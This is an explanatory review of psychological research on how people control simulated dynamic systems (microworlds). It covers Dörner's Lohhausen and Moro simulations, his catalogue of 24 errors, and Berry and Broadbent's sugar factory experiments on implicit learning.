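# Microworld research on how people understand and control complex dynamic systems

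## What a microworld is and how control of a system is measured

A microworld is a simulated system, usually on a computer, that a person tries to control over many steps while researchers record the person's actions and what they learn about the system. The system may be a town, a forest on fire, a small company or a national economy reduced to two equations. Some microworlds have two variables and others have more than 2,000. Psychologists began using them in earnest in the 1970s, when computers first let them set problems that keep changing while someone works on them. Until then, research on problem solving had used chess and the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle in which one moves disks between pegs), where the player can see everything and nothing changes until the player moves.

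The kind of task a microworld poses is called dynamic decision making. Elg (1996), in *An Approach for Understanding Learning and Decision Making in Complex Dynamic Systems*, traces the concept to the American psychologist Ward Edwards, who described it in 1962. Brehmer and Nählinder (2004), in *Achieving what cannot be done*, give the definition most researchers use: the task requires a series of decisions, the decisions depend on one another, the state of the task changes both by itself and because of what the person does, and the person has to decide in real time. Researchers often drop the real-time requirement but keep the other three. In the Tailorshop, a simulated small company, participants make decisions for each of twelve fictitious months, and the program waits for them.

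### A shower as a dynamic system

The remaining terms come from engineering and management science. *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (Gonzalez and Quesada, 2003) names time delays, stocks and flows, and feedback processes as the basic building blocks of a complex dynamic system. A shower in an old house, for example, has all of them.

Suppose the shower draws its hot water from a tank in the cellar. The hot water in the tank is a stock, an accumulated quantity, and the rates at which the heater adds to it and the shower drains it are flows. If the shower takes ten litres of hot water a minute and the heater makes four, the tank loses six litres a minute, and 90 litres will last 15 minutes. The water at the shower head feels the same throughout that time.

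The bather, the tap and the water form a feedback loop, a chain of effects by which an action changes the conditions of later actions. The bather feels cold and turns the tap, which changes the temperature they will respond to next. In this house there is also a feedback delay, the time between an action and the moment its effect occurs or becomes visible, because warmer water takes ten seconds to travel up the pipe. A bather who turns the tap one notch every two seconds while the water stays cold will have turned it five times before the effect of the first turn arrives. If one notch was enough, the tap is now four notches too high. The water becomes scalding, and when the bather turns the tap back just as hastily, it becomes freezing. A bather can avoid this by turning the tap once and waiting ten seconds, but that takes patience and knowledge of the delay.

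Researchers distinguish three kinds of delay, which Brehmer and Nählinder describe using a simulated forest fire. The time constant is the time the process itself takes, such as the time fire engines need to drive to a fire and put it out. Dead time is a period after a command in which nothing happens. The third kind is late reporting, where the engines act on time but the person in charge hears about it afterwards. Participants can watch a time constant unfold on the screen but have to infer dead time and late reports, which may be why they cope much worse with those two.

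Opacity is the property of a system whose variables or inner links the person cannot see. The bather sees neither the water in the pipe nor the level in the tank. Funke, in *Solving Complex Problems*, a review of the early German work, describes two ways it arises. Sometimes only symptoms are visible, and the person must infer the state behind them. In other systems the person could look up any variable, but there are so many that they have to choose a few. In *Personality traits and complex problem solving*, Kipman, Bartholdy and colleagues (2022) note that the version of the city-building game Cities: Skylines they gave to 242 psychiatric patients was mostly opaque in this second sense.

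A simulated system can contain a feedback loop in a single line of arithmetic. Funke describes an experiment from 1970 in which Gernot Kleiter had people play a retailer whose goods spoil if nobody buys them in time. Each unit sold earned money and each unsold unit lost some. Demand moved by the following rule, where chance adds a small random amount:

next demand = present demand + 0.25 × (amount stocked − present demand) + chance

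A retailer who faces a demand of 100 and stocks 140 will, apart from chance variation, face a demand of 110 next time. The retailer loses money on 40 spoiled units but gains customers. In half of the conditions, Kleiter changed the coefficient from 0.25 to −0.25, so the same purchase cuts demand to 90. Forty people played for up to 50 rounds without knowing the rule, and only two in each of the two conditions made a profit. The system is tiny and a schoolchild could do the calculations, but players had difficulty finding out from their sales that their own purchases were changing demand.

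### Four conditions for control

Berndt Brehmer (1940–2014), a psychologist at Uppsala University and later the Swedish Defence University, did the most to give this research a common framework. Bjurström and Bakken (2022), in *Dynamic Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, recount how his most cited article, from 1992, proposed control theory as a way to organise the field and microworlds as its experimental method. Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats, which hold a quantity at a set value. Brehmer took from it four conditions for controlling anything: a goal, a way to observe the state of the system, a way to affect that state, and a model of the system, meaning an idea of what leads to what. For someone taking a shower, these are a comfortable temperature, the skin, the tap, and the knowledge that the water responds ten seconds late.

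An experimenter who builds a microworld can weaken any of the four, and much of the variation among experiments comes from which one they weaken.

A goal is less useful when the experimenter leaves it vague. In Lohhausen, participants acted as mayor of a simulated small town and were told only to make sure it prospered. Goals can also conflict, as in Funke's example of a manager who wants high profits but must pay high wages to find good workers.

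A system is harder to observe when it is opaque or when reports arrive late and describe a state that has already passed. Experimenters can also withhold some of the information. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, describes a moon-landing simulation in which Walter Hussy gave one group figures on the effects of different braking manoeuvres and on some of the craft's current states, and told another group that the gauges were out of order.

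Experimenters weaken the power to act less than any other condition. They may delay actions through dead time, attach a cost to them or limit how many a person can take at once, but removing them altogether would turn the task into forecasting. A few studies have done this. In a 1985 predator-prey simulation that Funke reviews, participants only predicted the numbers of animals at 35 successive points and could not influence them.

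Hardly any experimenters give participants a model of the system, so participants have to build one from what they see while they are already trying to control it. The clearest example is a system that Mackinnon and Wearing (1985) named Black Box, which had one input, one output and a goal value for the output. Participants could see both numbers through all 75 trials but were not told what linked them. They adapted quickly when the experimenters changed how strongly the system amplified their inputs. They controlled it better when its output depended on a longer run of their past inputs, so a single bad decision presumably counted for less.

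People may also start with a wrong model of the system. In an experiment that Buchner reports, Jens Beckmann presented the same equations either as an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges or as a cherry tree, with water, light and warmth to regulate and cherries, leaves and insects to count. People learned a good deal about the machine but nothing about the cherry tree, presumably because they already had beliefs about trees and saw no reason to test them. Elg cites Brehmer for the view that a correct model is the most important component of a correct decision. Beckmann's result fits this view well, but it also shows that a familiar setting can hinder learning.

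Brehmer reasoned that delays and side effects are common in real systems, so one should expect people who deal with such systems to fall short of the best possible result.

### Three origins

German work on microworlds began in the mid-1970s with Dietrich Dörner, later of the University of Bamberg. He and his colleagues thought laboratory puzzles were too simple and static to show how people handle economic or political problems, so they replaced them with simulated towns, factories and developing countries. The best known is Lohhausen, which participants governed for eight two-hour sessions, far too little time to take in its 2,000 or more variables. Dörner (1990) wanted to understand in general how people regulate their actions in complex situations, and he listed what such situations require: formulating goals, designing a model of the system, forecasting its development, planning and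 deciding, and checking one's own hypotheses and strategies. German researchers call this complex problem solving. The term covers both the activity of finding out how an unfamiliar, changing system works and bringing it to a goal, and the ability that may underlie it. Much of the research compared people who did well with people who did badly. Buchner objects that nobody can fully analyse simulations on this scale, so experimenters cannot vary their properties in a controlled way, and that repeatedly using the same poorly understood simulation does not solve the problem. To address this, Joachim Funke, then at Bonn, built small systems from linear equations, so that he knew all their properties.

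In Britain, Donald Broadbent had started with a simple system so that he could analyse the psychological processes of the people controlling it. In a study he published in 1977, participants managed a city's traffic by setting the interval between buses and the price of parking. Two simultaneous linear equations determined how many people rode each bus and how many parking spaces stayed free. He was struck that people learned to control the traffic satisfactorily but could not answer questions about how it worked. He, Dianne Berry and their co-workers spent years studying the conditions under which people's control of a system does not match their ability to answer questions about it.

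The American line began with Jay Forrester, an engineer who moved to the management school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1956 and published *Industrial Dynamics*, the founding book of system dynamics, in 1961. Forrester described a firm as a set of stocks and flows joined by feedback loops, wrote the equations down and used a computer to calculate how orders and inventories would swing over the years. He was interested in the behaviour of the firm and the industry, and experiments on the people inside came later, above all from John Sterman at MIT from the late 1980s. Sterman wanted to see how the large movements of an economy arise from people's small decisions. Others at MIT followed with simulated property and oil-tanker markets. The same group turned its models into "management flight simulators", on which business students could practise. Elg, who hoped to combine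 this tradition with the psychologists', remarked that the simulators still needed flight recorders, meaning some measure of what the decision makers did and what they believed at the time.

### What researchers measure

Researchers record control performance, which is how close a participant brings the system to its goal and how well they keep it there. They also record verbalizable knowledge, which is what the participant can say about the system when asked.

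Control performance is easy to score when the goal is a number. Kipman and colleagues started each patient with a city of 2,600 residents and asked them to reach 5,000 within two hours, while keeping average satisfaction at 75 per cent or higher and the city's bank balance above zero. Their score is the average growth in population from one time point to the next, multiplied by the largest population reached as a share of the 5,000. It leaves out satisfaction and money, so a patient who grew the city fast and then ran out of funds could in principle score well and still fail the task. The researchers recorded success or failure separately. When the goal is vague, researchers have to decide what counts as doing well. For Lohhausen, Dörner's group combined six main criteria, some of them subjective assessments. In the Tailorshop, the usual score is the capital a participant has accumulated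 after twelve months, a measure that Buchner considers rather arbitrary.

A raw score means little without something to hold it against. Researchers use three kinds of yardstick.

- **A computed optimum.** Where the mathematics is manageable, researchers can work out the best possible action at every step. Hussy scored his moon landers by the average distance between what they did and what the optimal input would have been. Brehmer and Nählinder set the number of map squares lost to a fire against the number a participant would have lost with the correct commands. For a simulation like Lohhausen nobody can calculate such a figure.
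- **A simple rule.** Any simulation will run under a fixed rule in place of a person, even one too tangled for an optimum. For Kleiter's retailer the rule might be to stock each day whatever customers asked for the day before. If participants do worse than the rule, they would have gained by following it and not thinking about the system at all.
- **Other participants.** Gonzalez and Quesada counted as good performers those who scored at least one standard deviation above the mean of their 64 participants, and as poor performers those at least one below it, which left them with two groups of 12. This works for any system. It ranks people against each other and leaves open whether even the best of them had the system under control.

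The same person may seem to control a microworld well when compared with other participants but very badly when compared with the best possible performance. Researchers still disagree about which comparison is fair.

The simplest way to measure verbalizable knowledge is Broadbent's method of asking questions after the session. Funke wanted something more exact, and his article *Dealing with Dynamic Systems* describes a two-phase procedure. Participants first explore an unknown system to find out its causal structure, which the researcher has them record in a diagram. They receive a goal state only in the second phase, when they try to bring the system to it. The diagram captures structural knowledge, which covers which variables affect which, in what direction and how strongly. Funke supposed that people acquire this knowledge piece by piece, adding details such as a link's direction and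 relative strength to a causal model as they explore.

Separating learning from steering has an advantage over having people do both at once, because a participant who steers well may never have tried the actions that would reveal how the system works. Measures of control and of knowledge can also give different results for the same session. In a 1989 Tailorshop study that Buchner discusses, Hörmann and Thomas recorded each participant's final capital and counted how many relations between the system's 24 variables the participant could reproduce correctly afterwards. They used the number of relations, not the capital, to measure how well the participant understood the company.

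## Dörner's simulated town and developing countries

Dietrich Dörner wanted to know whether human thinking can cope with surroundings that are complex, opaque and quick to change. Politicians and managers face such surroundings in their work, but they were hard to study because they do not like researchers watching them and their biographies are often patchy or false. Many readers who wrote to German newspapers believed they could do a politician's job much better if given the chance. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, Dörner (1983) explained that his group decided to let them try in a simulation.

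### Lohhausen

Lohhausen is a fictional small town in Central Europe. Each participant governed it for ten simulated years, spread over the eight sessions, with more power than any real mayor has. Participants could change taxes, housing policy, working conditions, leisure facilities and much else. The opening instructions mentioned many problems, some important and some trivial, including high youth unemployment, a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and poor transport links to the surrounding area. Nobody told the participants which problems mattered most or gave them a list of possible decisions. They asked the experimenter questions and announced their decisions, and the computer calculated the effects on the town.

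The researchers recorded the sessions on audio or video tape. They measured how often elements such as questions and decisions occurred and how likely one was to follow another. Most participants soon took the game very seriously, and some became angry or sad about what happened to their town.

To show how far apart the results could be, Dörner plotted five variables for a good participant, code-named Konrad, and a poor one called Marcus. The variables were the town's capital, its production, the citizens' satisfaction, the number of unemployed and the number of people looking for a home. Dörner's group based six criteria on quantities like these and combined them into a score. "Good" here means better than the other participants.

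The study became widely known through Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, which appeared in German in 1989 and in English in 1996. The English edition calls the town Greenvale.

### Tanaland and Moro

Dörner had already applied the method to a developing country in Tanaland, a simulation he and Franz Reither published in 1978. Participants had dictatorial power over a fictional region of Africa. Those who improved medical care and the food supply often did well for years and then faced a famine, because the population had grown faster than the harvests.

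An invented example shows why a ruler may not see the famine coming. Suppose a region has 1,000 inhabitants and enough food for 1,100. The population grows by 5 per cent a year, and the ruler's farming programme adds enough food for another 60 people each year. The surplus grows for four years, until there is food for about 125 more people than live there. It then shrinks, slowly at first, and runs out in the thirteenth year. A ruler who judges the programme by the first four annual reports will conclude that it works and may expand medical care, which makes the famine come sooner.

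Moro is a later simulation, from 1986, with a similar trap. *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes its rules in detail. The Moros are a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads on the southern edge of the Sahel who live on millet and cattle. The participant is a development aid worker who has 20 simulated years to improve their lives, using money that is officially a loan. The program has 65 variables, and participants can ask for the values of 45. It also contains 25 possible actions, which participants have to think of themselves. In the original version, they sit at a desk while a facilitator operates the computer and reads out its answers, alarm messages and the Moros' complaints. If a participant proposes an action the program does not contain, such as developing tourism, the facilitator refuses with a plausible excuse.

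Dörner and Güss observed one team that skipped any discussion of goals and went straight to the problems in the instructions, which were too little water and a growing number of tsetse flies. These flies infect cattle with sleeping sickness.

1. The team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide.
2. With more water and less disease, the herd grew.
3. The larger herd ate all the grass.
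4. The cattle destroyed the vegetation, which could not recover.

Thirst and sleeping sickness had kept the herd small. Once the team removed both, only a shortage of grass could stop the herd growing, and by the time grass ran short the cattle had ruined the pasture. Heavy use of the wells also lowers the groundwater, which is a slower danger. In 1990 Dörner told a story with the same sequence as though it had happened in Burkina Faso, and in his version the Moros were considerably better off ten years after the first wells. During those years, hardly anything a participant would think to check gave cause for alarm.

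Other teams ended up with too few cattle. One reasoned that the Moros slaughter 150 cows a year and that a herd grows by 25 per cent annually, so 1,000 cows would produce 250 calves, more than enough. It sold the rest of the herd and at first earned well. But a herd with many young animals has far fewer calves. If only 600 of the 1,000 cows were old enough to breed, they would have 150 calves, only enough to replace the cows the Moros slaughter, and every death from sleeping sickness would shrink the herd. The growing tribe also ate more beef each year. The herd declined steeply, and the team had to spend a lot of money to get back to the roughly 2,800 cattle it needed.

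A third team sprayed against the tsetse fly, found that the count had gone from about 30,000 to 30,500, and stopped because the spraying seemed to do nothing. The spraying had been keeping the number of flies from rising much, and when it stopped, the flies multiplied and the herd collapsed.

### How good and poor participants differed

Dörner compared only the most and least successful participants. They differed first in how they handled vague goals. Told to make a town better, some worked out exactly what they wanted and set priorities. Others worked like a repair service, taking up the most conspicuous complaint and dropping it as soon as a more conspicuous one came along. The researchers measured this by correlating how each person's decisions were spread over different areas in one Lohhausen session with how they were spread in the next. The correlations were fairly high for good participants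 and low for poor ones.

Good participants, who stuck to their priorities, made more decisions overall and more for each goal. Someone trying to relieve the housing shortage would order building work and also add supporting measures, such as arranging finance. Poor participants made decisions that had little to do with one another. Good participants also tended to announce their decisions together at the end of a session, while poor ones scattered them throughout.

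The two groups asked similar questions at first, but later the good participants asked fewer and more detailed ones. They also tended to repeat the answers in their own words. For example, when told that 353 apprentices had no training place, they would say something like "so that's 353 school leavers without a place". Dörner thought this habit reflected how they processed information.

Good participants stayed with a topic for a long time, went into detail and came back to the main point. Poor participants either jumped from topic to topic, which Dörner called thematic vagabonding, or became absorbed in a minor problem. They were less likely to stop and ask whether their approach was working. According to *The Logic of Failure*, the two groups proposed hypotheses about the town equally often, but the good participants tested theirs more often.

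Participants who performed poorly reacted to failure with aggression or flight significantly more often than those who performed well. Across the simulations, some participants threatened factory workers with execution for sabotage when production fell, or dismissed them in large numbers as punishment. One participant responded to a simulated famine by saying that the people would have to tighten their belts and suffer for the sake of their grandchildren. Others developed headaches, forgot appointments, or suddenly wanted to discuss the purpose of the experiment instead of the town's problems.

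### Dörner's explanation

Dörner started from the premise that people can store a vast amount of linked knowledge but can take in and process very little new information at a time. A changing, unfamiliar system requires them to process a lot of new information. Because they can attend to only a few things at once, they tend to deal with current problems and neglect side effects in other parts of the system and problems that will only develop later.

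This limit applies to everybody, so it cannot by itself explain why Konrad did better than Marcus. Dörner therefore added a theory of how a person with many things to do moves from one to another. Each intention competes for attention, and the one with the greatest pressure at a given moment determines what the person does. He expressed the pressure at time *t* as

pressure = the smaller of *w* / (1 + e^(−a(t − T))) and *w* / (1 + e^(−b(T − t)))

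Here *w* is the importance of the intention and *T* is the time by which the person has to act on it. The values *a* and *b* depend on how effective the person expects to be. The first expression rises over time and the second falls, so the pressure rises until *T* and then falls. If *w* is 10 and *a* and *b* are both 1, the pressure is about 1.2 two days before *T*, 5 at *T*, and 1.2 two days later. Dörner's everyday example is someone who remembers at a quarter to six that they still have to buy bread.

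The pressure stays high until the person has finished if things go well, but it drops if they go badly, and another intention may then take over. Dörner ran this model on a computer and varied only the expected effectiveness. High values produced calm, orderly work, while low values made the program jump between intentions or get stuck on unimportant details, as he had seen in participants who did poorly.

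Dörner attributed some people's lasting confidence to their use of analogies. Someone who has never run an economy can picture money as water flowing between tanks, and someone who knows nothing about making refrigerators can start by thinking about how to roll a cigarette. Such comparisons are never quite right, but they help people work out what to ask next. Participants who did poorly often complained that nothing occurred to them. Dörner believed they lacked the ability to draw analogies and therefore soon felt helpless.

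In Dörner's account, helplessness sets off an emergency reaction. People plan as little as possible, take the first option that looks workable, fall back on what they already know and stop learning from contrary evidence. They also become more likely to attack, flee or give up. Dörner remarked that this may have been a sensible response to a sabre-toothed tiger but is of little use when the warning arrives by telex. He assumed that the relative frequency of such reactions is one minus the expected effectiveness, so a person who expects to succeed 80 per cent of the time would react this way in about one case in five. He expected mostly aggression when this frequency is low, and more flight and resignation as it rises.

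Dörner thought the program's behaviour looked like a real person's, but he said he did not yet know whether it could predict what a given person would do.

By 2022 Dörner had shifted the emphasis from limited capacity to feelings. He and Dominik Güss argued that people make these errors mainly to protect their sense of competence. They compare three human needs to tanks that experience fills and drains: affiliation (belonging to a group), certainty and competence. A failure lowers the level in the competence tank, which raises arousal and makes thinking quicker and more superficial. The person then looks for a way to refill the tank, such as doing detailed calculations, making a bold decision or shouting at someone, which may have nothing to do with the problem. This brings immediate relief but later damages the simulated town or tribe.

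### The 24 errors

Dörner and Güss based this account on three simulations. In CHOCO FINE, participants run a chocolate company in Vienna with more than 1,000 variables, and their main problem is too much information. In Moro, the difficulty is balancing people, millet, cattle, pasture and water. In WINFIRE, a fire-fighting simulation with 30 variables that lasts about 15 minutes, the main problem is speed. Seventy-five German and Austrian managers on training courses worked on CHOCO FINE, Moro or both, 535 students from five countries worked on WINFIRE, and 114 German and American students worked on Moro. The researchers watched and took notes, then sorted the errors they saw by the steps of problem solving.

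| Step | Errors |
|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | Denying reality; overgeneralising a plan that once worked; assuming things will stay as they are; perceiving inaccurately |
| Defining goals | Setting goals for the present state only; letting secondary goals decide |
| Gathering information | Getting lost in detail; misinterpreting information; ignoring unwelcome findings as a team |
| Explaining and predicting | Drawing overgeneral conclusions; not analysing causes; ignoring links between variables; blaming the wrong cause; oversimplifying a hypothesis; drawing a hasty analogy |
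| Planning, deciding and acting | Applying a method rigidly; making drastic decisions; avoiding decisions; overplanning; underplanning; attending to one problem only; putting group harmony first |
| Evaluating the outcome | Overconfidence; not checking the effects of an action |

They use the well-drilling team to illustrate underplanning and the team that sold its cattle to illustrate ignoring links between variables. To illustrate getting lost in detail, they describe groups that had three hours for 24 simulated months of Moro and spent 90 minutes before making their first decision. One CHOCO FINE team believed that its nut chocolate was losing customers to a competitor with better offers, although its production table showed that it had made no nut chocolate in the first half of the month. A WINFIRE participant let the mayor's house burn, reasoning that the mayor did nothing for the people,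 and the fire destroyed the whole city and spread to the forest.

Dörner and Güss say they did not measure how often each error occurs, or whether managers and students make different ones. They compare themselves to ethnographers, who first describe what they find. But their examples come very unevenly from the three groups, with about 15 of the 24 from CHOCO FINE, which only the managers played, and only four from the 535 students on WINFIRE. Readers can't tell from the list whether an error is typical or whether one team made it once.

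The researchers' explanations of the errors are weaker than their descriptions, because they observed what people did but inferred why. They usually say that a motive was "probably" or "possibly" at work. They also explain opposite errors in the same way, saying that groups protect their sense of competence or certainty both when they plan too much and when they rush into action or put off deciding. Such an account needs to predict which people will make which error, and theirs mostly does not. Although they propose that the wish to preserve competence lies behind all 24 errors, their summary gives time pressure as the only motive for two of them.

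Dörner and Güss chose microworlds partly because people who analyse real disasters already know how things turned out and can easily find someone to blame. Watching participants as they play avoids some of this hindsight, but the researchers still sometimes recognise an error by its bad result. For example, one CHOCO FINE team copied a competitor's milk chocolate and lost customers, though Dörner and Güss concede that such copying can succeed under the right conditions.

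Güss and two colleagues had already studied errors statistically in WINFIRE, one of the three simulations. Their 2015 study found that participants made fewer errors over time and that errors predicted performance. This supports the view that the errors matter, but it does not show that people make them to protect their sense of competence.

### What the researchers varied

The Lohhausen findings rest mainly on comparing people. Funke (2004), in *Komplexes Problemlösen*, describes this as the distinguishing feature of Dörner's approach, in which researchers keep the system the same and look for characteristics that go with success or failure. Dörner reported that neither intelligence, education, nor the choice between science and the humanities explained the differences in performance. Strohhecker, in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, notes that later studies with more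 advanced tests did find a moderate link with intelligence.

Comparing only the best and worst participants shows the range of behaviour, as Dörner intended, but makes the differences look larger than they are in the whole group. It also doesn't establish the direction of causation. Jumping between topics may ruin a town, but a mayor whose town is already in trouble hears more complaints, has more reason to change topic and is more likely to lose their temper. Dörner observed that the two groups asked similar questions at the start and differed only later, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. His own theory allows for both, because it holds that failure lowers confidence and low confidence leads to further failure. If so, a small early difference, perhaps due to a lucky decision, could grow into a large one, and the good and poor participants need not have differed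 much as people.

The researchers varied one thing in Lohhausen, the training participants received. Funke noted in 1995 that many people overlook this part of the study because its results were much less striking than the low correlations with intelligence tests.

Dörner's explanation centres on the participants' sense of competence, but nobody varied it. An experimenter could do so by falsely telling some people that they had done badly on a practice run, then counting their errors in the real one. If the theory is right, they should plan more superficially and avoid or deny problems more often than people who believe they did well. As a more modest first step, Dörner and Güss propose measuring competence, arousal and heart rate to see whether these change along with people's decisions.

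## The sugar factory: controlling a system without being able to explain it

Dörner's group learned about participants mainly from what the participants said and asked. Donald Broadbent had reason to be wary of this, because people in his traffic experiment had managed the buses and car parks well but could not answer questions about them. At Oxford, Berry and Broadbent (1984) studied this gap between performance and explanation in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, using a simulated factory governed by a one-line rule.

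### The rule

The participant manages a sugar factory. On each turn they choose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, in steps of a hundred, and the computer tells them how much sugar the factory made, which is always between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. They have to reach 9,000 tons and stay there. If workers are counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, both run from 1 to 12, and the rule is

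output = 2 × workforce − previous output + chance

Chance is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. The program raises any result below 1 to 1 and lowers any result above 12 to 12. The experimenters do not tell participants the rule.

The odd part of the equation is the minus sign, which means that the more sugar the factory made last time, the less the same workforce will make this time. The game starts with 6 hundred workers and an output of 6. Leaving out chance, a manager who wants an output of 9 and raises the workforce to 9 gets 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. If the manager keeps the workforce at 9, the next output is 18 − 12 = 6, and output then keeps alternating between 12 and 6. If the manager instead responds to the 12 by cutting the workforce to 6, output falls to 0, which the program displays as 1.

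The right workforce is midway between the current output and the target. If output is 6 and the target is 9, the right workforce is 7.5, because 2 × 7.5 − 6 = 9. A workforce of 9 then keeps output at 9, because 2 × 9 − 9 = 9. But the workforce can only be set in whole hundreds, so the manager has to choose 7 or 8, which gives an output of 8 or 10. After an output of 8, a workforce of 8 keeps it there. Experimenters count outputs of 8, 9 and 10 as on target, but they do not tell the participants.

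Chance makes a constant workforce of 9 even less reliable. If a random push leaves the output one step above the target, the output will be one step below on the next turn, then one above again, until another push changes it. The midway rule removes the old error every time. A manager who knew this rule and rounded to the nearest hundred would be on target in about 25 turns out of 30.

Berry and Broadbent also used this rule with a second cover story. Participants talked to a "computer person" by choosing adjectives for different degrees of intimacy, and they had to make the person very friendly and keep them that way. On the scale that later experimenters used, which has twelve steps from Very Rude to Loving, Very Friendly is step 9, the equivalent of 9,000 tons. A participant who was Very Friendly to a Polite person (step 6) would get a Loving reply, and if the participant stayed Very Friendly,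 the person would go back to Polite.

### The experiments of 1984

In the first of three experiments, participants controlled the system without any preparation and then filled in a questionnaire. In a typical question, the factory had 600 workers and had made 6,000 tons, and participants had to predict what it would make next with 900 workers (12,000 tons). Practice made people significantly better at controlling the system but no better at answering the questions.

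In the other two experiments, Berry and Broadbent added training and had some people think aloud as they worked. When Berry and Broadbent explained how the system behaved, participants answered more questions correctly but controlled it no better. Thinking aloud without the explanation improved neither their answers nor their control. Participants who received the explanation and thought aloud controlled the system better. Perhaps talking through each decision made them apply an explanation that the others understood but did not use.

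In each of ten experimental conditions, Berry and Broadbent correlated the number of turns each person spent on target with their score on the questionnaire. Nine of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.31, so people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. This result was shaky, as the correlations ranged from −0.80 to 0.21 and only one was significantly below zero by itself, although the average was also significantly below zero.

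Berry and Broadbent also asked people to write down how they had done the task. Many left the answer blank, saying they could not put it into words. Others gave unhelpful answers, such as that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level.

### Two ways of learning

Broadbent and his colleagues took these results as a sign of implicit learning. The review *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) defines this as learning about the structure of something fairly complex, without necessarily intending to, in a way that makes the knowledge hard to express. Most people learn the grammar of their first language this way.

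In 1988 Hayes and Broadbent proposed two modes of learning. A person in the explicit mode concentrates on a few variables, tries to work out how they are related and can report the result. A person in the implicit mode passively takes in which events occur together. Some of the researchers suspected that these modes interfere with each other. If so, people who learn to run the factory implicitly would gain less knowledge that they can report, which would explain the negative correlations.

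Broadbent's group thought people learn obvious ("salient") relationships explicitly and hidden ("non-salient") ones implicitly. In *The combination of explicit and implicit learning processes in task control* (Berry and Broadbent, 1987), people had to control the factory's output while staying on good terms with its trade union, a task that involved both kinds of relationship. Participants could answer questions about the salient relationships but had difficulty with the non-salient ones.

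A year later, Berry and Broadbent made two versions of the computer person that differed only by a one-turn delay in feedback. In the salient version, the person's friendliness is the participant's own friendliness on that turn, minus two steps, plus some random variation. In the non-salient version, it depends in the same way on the participant's friendliness one turn earlier. In both versions, the best way to keep the person Polite is to be Friendly on every turn. When Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey of the University of Sussex ran both versions with 48 people, participants did clearly better with the salient person. Averaged over the first and last ten turns, they were on target 6.5 times out of ten, compared with 4.9 with the non-salient person.

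After a first set of turns, Berry and Broadbent told half of their participants that it might help to work out exactly how the person's replies depended on their own. This advice helped people dealing with the salient person and made those dealing with the non-salient one do worse. The result is the best evidence in this line of work for two modes, since thinking about a task that was merely harder would not obviously make people worse at it. But a more ordinary explanation is that people who look for a rule in a system with a hidden delay will probably find a wrong one and act on it.

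Hayes and Broadbent also reversed the relationship once participants had learned to deal with one of the persons, so that the person became two steps friendlier than the participant instead of two steps less friendly. This disrupted the performance of participants with the non-salient person but not those with the salient one, who presumably knew the rule and could change it. When participants had to do a memory task at the same time, those with the non-salient person adapted more easily. That would make sense if the memory task used up the attention that explicit learning needs. But Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found that participants did better with the salient person whether or not they had a memory task. They concluded that the non-salient person was simply more difficult.

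### Why good controllers might know less

Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, explained the correlations without any conflict between modes of learning. Berry's co-authorship shows how far opinion had moved. They treated the factory as a table with 144 cells, one for every combination of previous output and workforce, each containing the output that follows. Participants see one cell per turn, and each question in the questionnaire asks about one cell. Someone who reaches the target early and stays near it keeps seeing the same few cells, while someone who keeps missing sees many different ones and is more likely to have seen those the questionnaire asks about.

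Buchner and colleagues expected the negative correlation only among people who learn something but don't work out the rule. People who learn nothing should do badly at both tasks, and people who work out the rule should do well at both.

In their first experiment, 38 students at the University of Bonn each ran the factory for two blocks of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who were on target more often had indeed seen fewer different cells (a correlation of −0.40), and those who had seen more cells answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between control and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. In the first block, control was not linked to the number of cells.

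Buchner and colleagues then used a statistical method to split the students into two groups by their control and questionnaire scores. The correlation between the two scores was −0.73 among the 28 students in the middle group and 0.61 among the other ten, who had done very well or very badly at both. Splitting the students by these scores would almost inevitably produce correlations like these. The better evidence is that the number of cells seen, which was not used to make the split, also correlated strongly with both scores in the middle group, at −0.67 with control and 0.64 with answers.

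These results are only correlations, so in a second experiment Buchner and colleagues tried to change how much of the table people saw. Eighty-one students worked through three blocks of 20 turns, some with the same target throughout and some with a new target in each block. Those whose target changed saw more cells, 39.5 on average compared with 31.1. They should therefore have answered more of the 24 questions correctly, but they answered fewer, 8.2 compared with 9.7. Buchner and colleagues suggest that these students had seen too many cells too few times to remember them. That is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. Among the students with a constant target, the correlations were similar to those in the first experiment.

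So the explanation has passed one test and failed another. It still shows that a negative correlation does not require two interfering modes of learning. As Buchner and colleagues say, it does not address the effects of practice and instruction, because their argument concerns only the negative correlations.

### How good was the control?

Talk of controlling a system without understanding it can overstate how well people control it. The students at Bonn were on target in an average of 7.6 of 30 turns in the first block and about nine in the second, an improvement too small to be statistically significant. Someone who knew the rule would have been on target in about 25.

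Five of Buchner and colleagues' 38 students had written that one should keep the workforce at about 900 to get 9,000 tons. This is wrong, but it is an easy mistake because the numbers match. The researchers also simulated 5,000 games of 30 turns in which a manager always hired 900 workers. This manager was on target 10.3 times on average, slightly more often than the average student, despite ignoring the factory's output. The simulated scores ranged from 0 to 29, depending only on luck.

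People did learn something, though. In *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* (2002), Niels Taatgen of the University of Groningen and Dieter Wallach of the University of Basel simulated players who picked a workforce at random, and these players were on target for an average of 5 turns out of 40. The human participants played 80 turns and were on target for about 10 of the last 40, which is about twice the chance level but far below what a player who knew the rule would achieve. The gap between what people can do and what they can explain is narrower than the early reports suggest, partly because people performed poorly at the task.

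### Remembering what worked

The small gains make more sense if people never learned a rule. Broadbent and two colleagues had suggested in 1986 that a participant builds up a kind of look-up table of remembered situations, each stored with the action taken and its result. Psychologists call each entry an instance. The person then chooses an action by finding the entry that best matches the current situation. This requires no understanding of how the factory works, and it would not help much with a questionnaire about the effects of actions the person has never tried.

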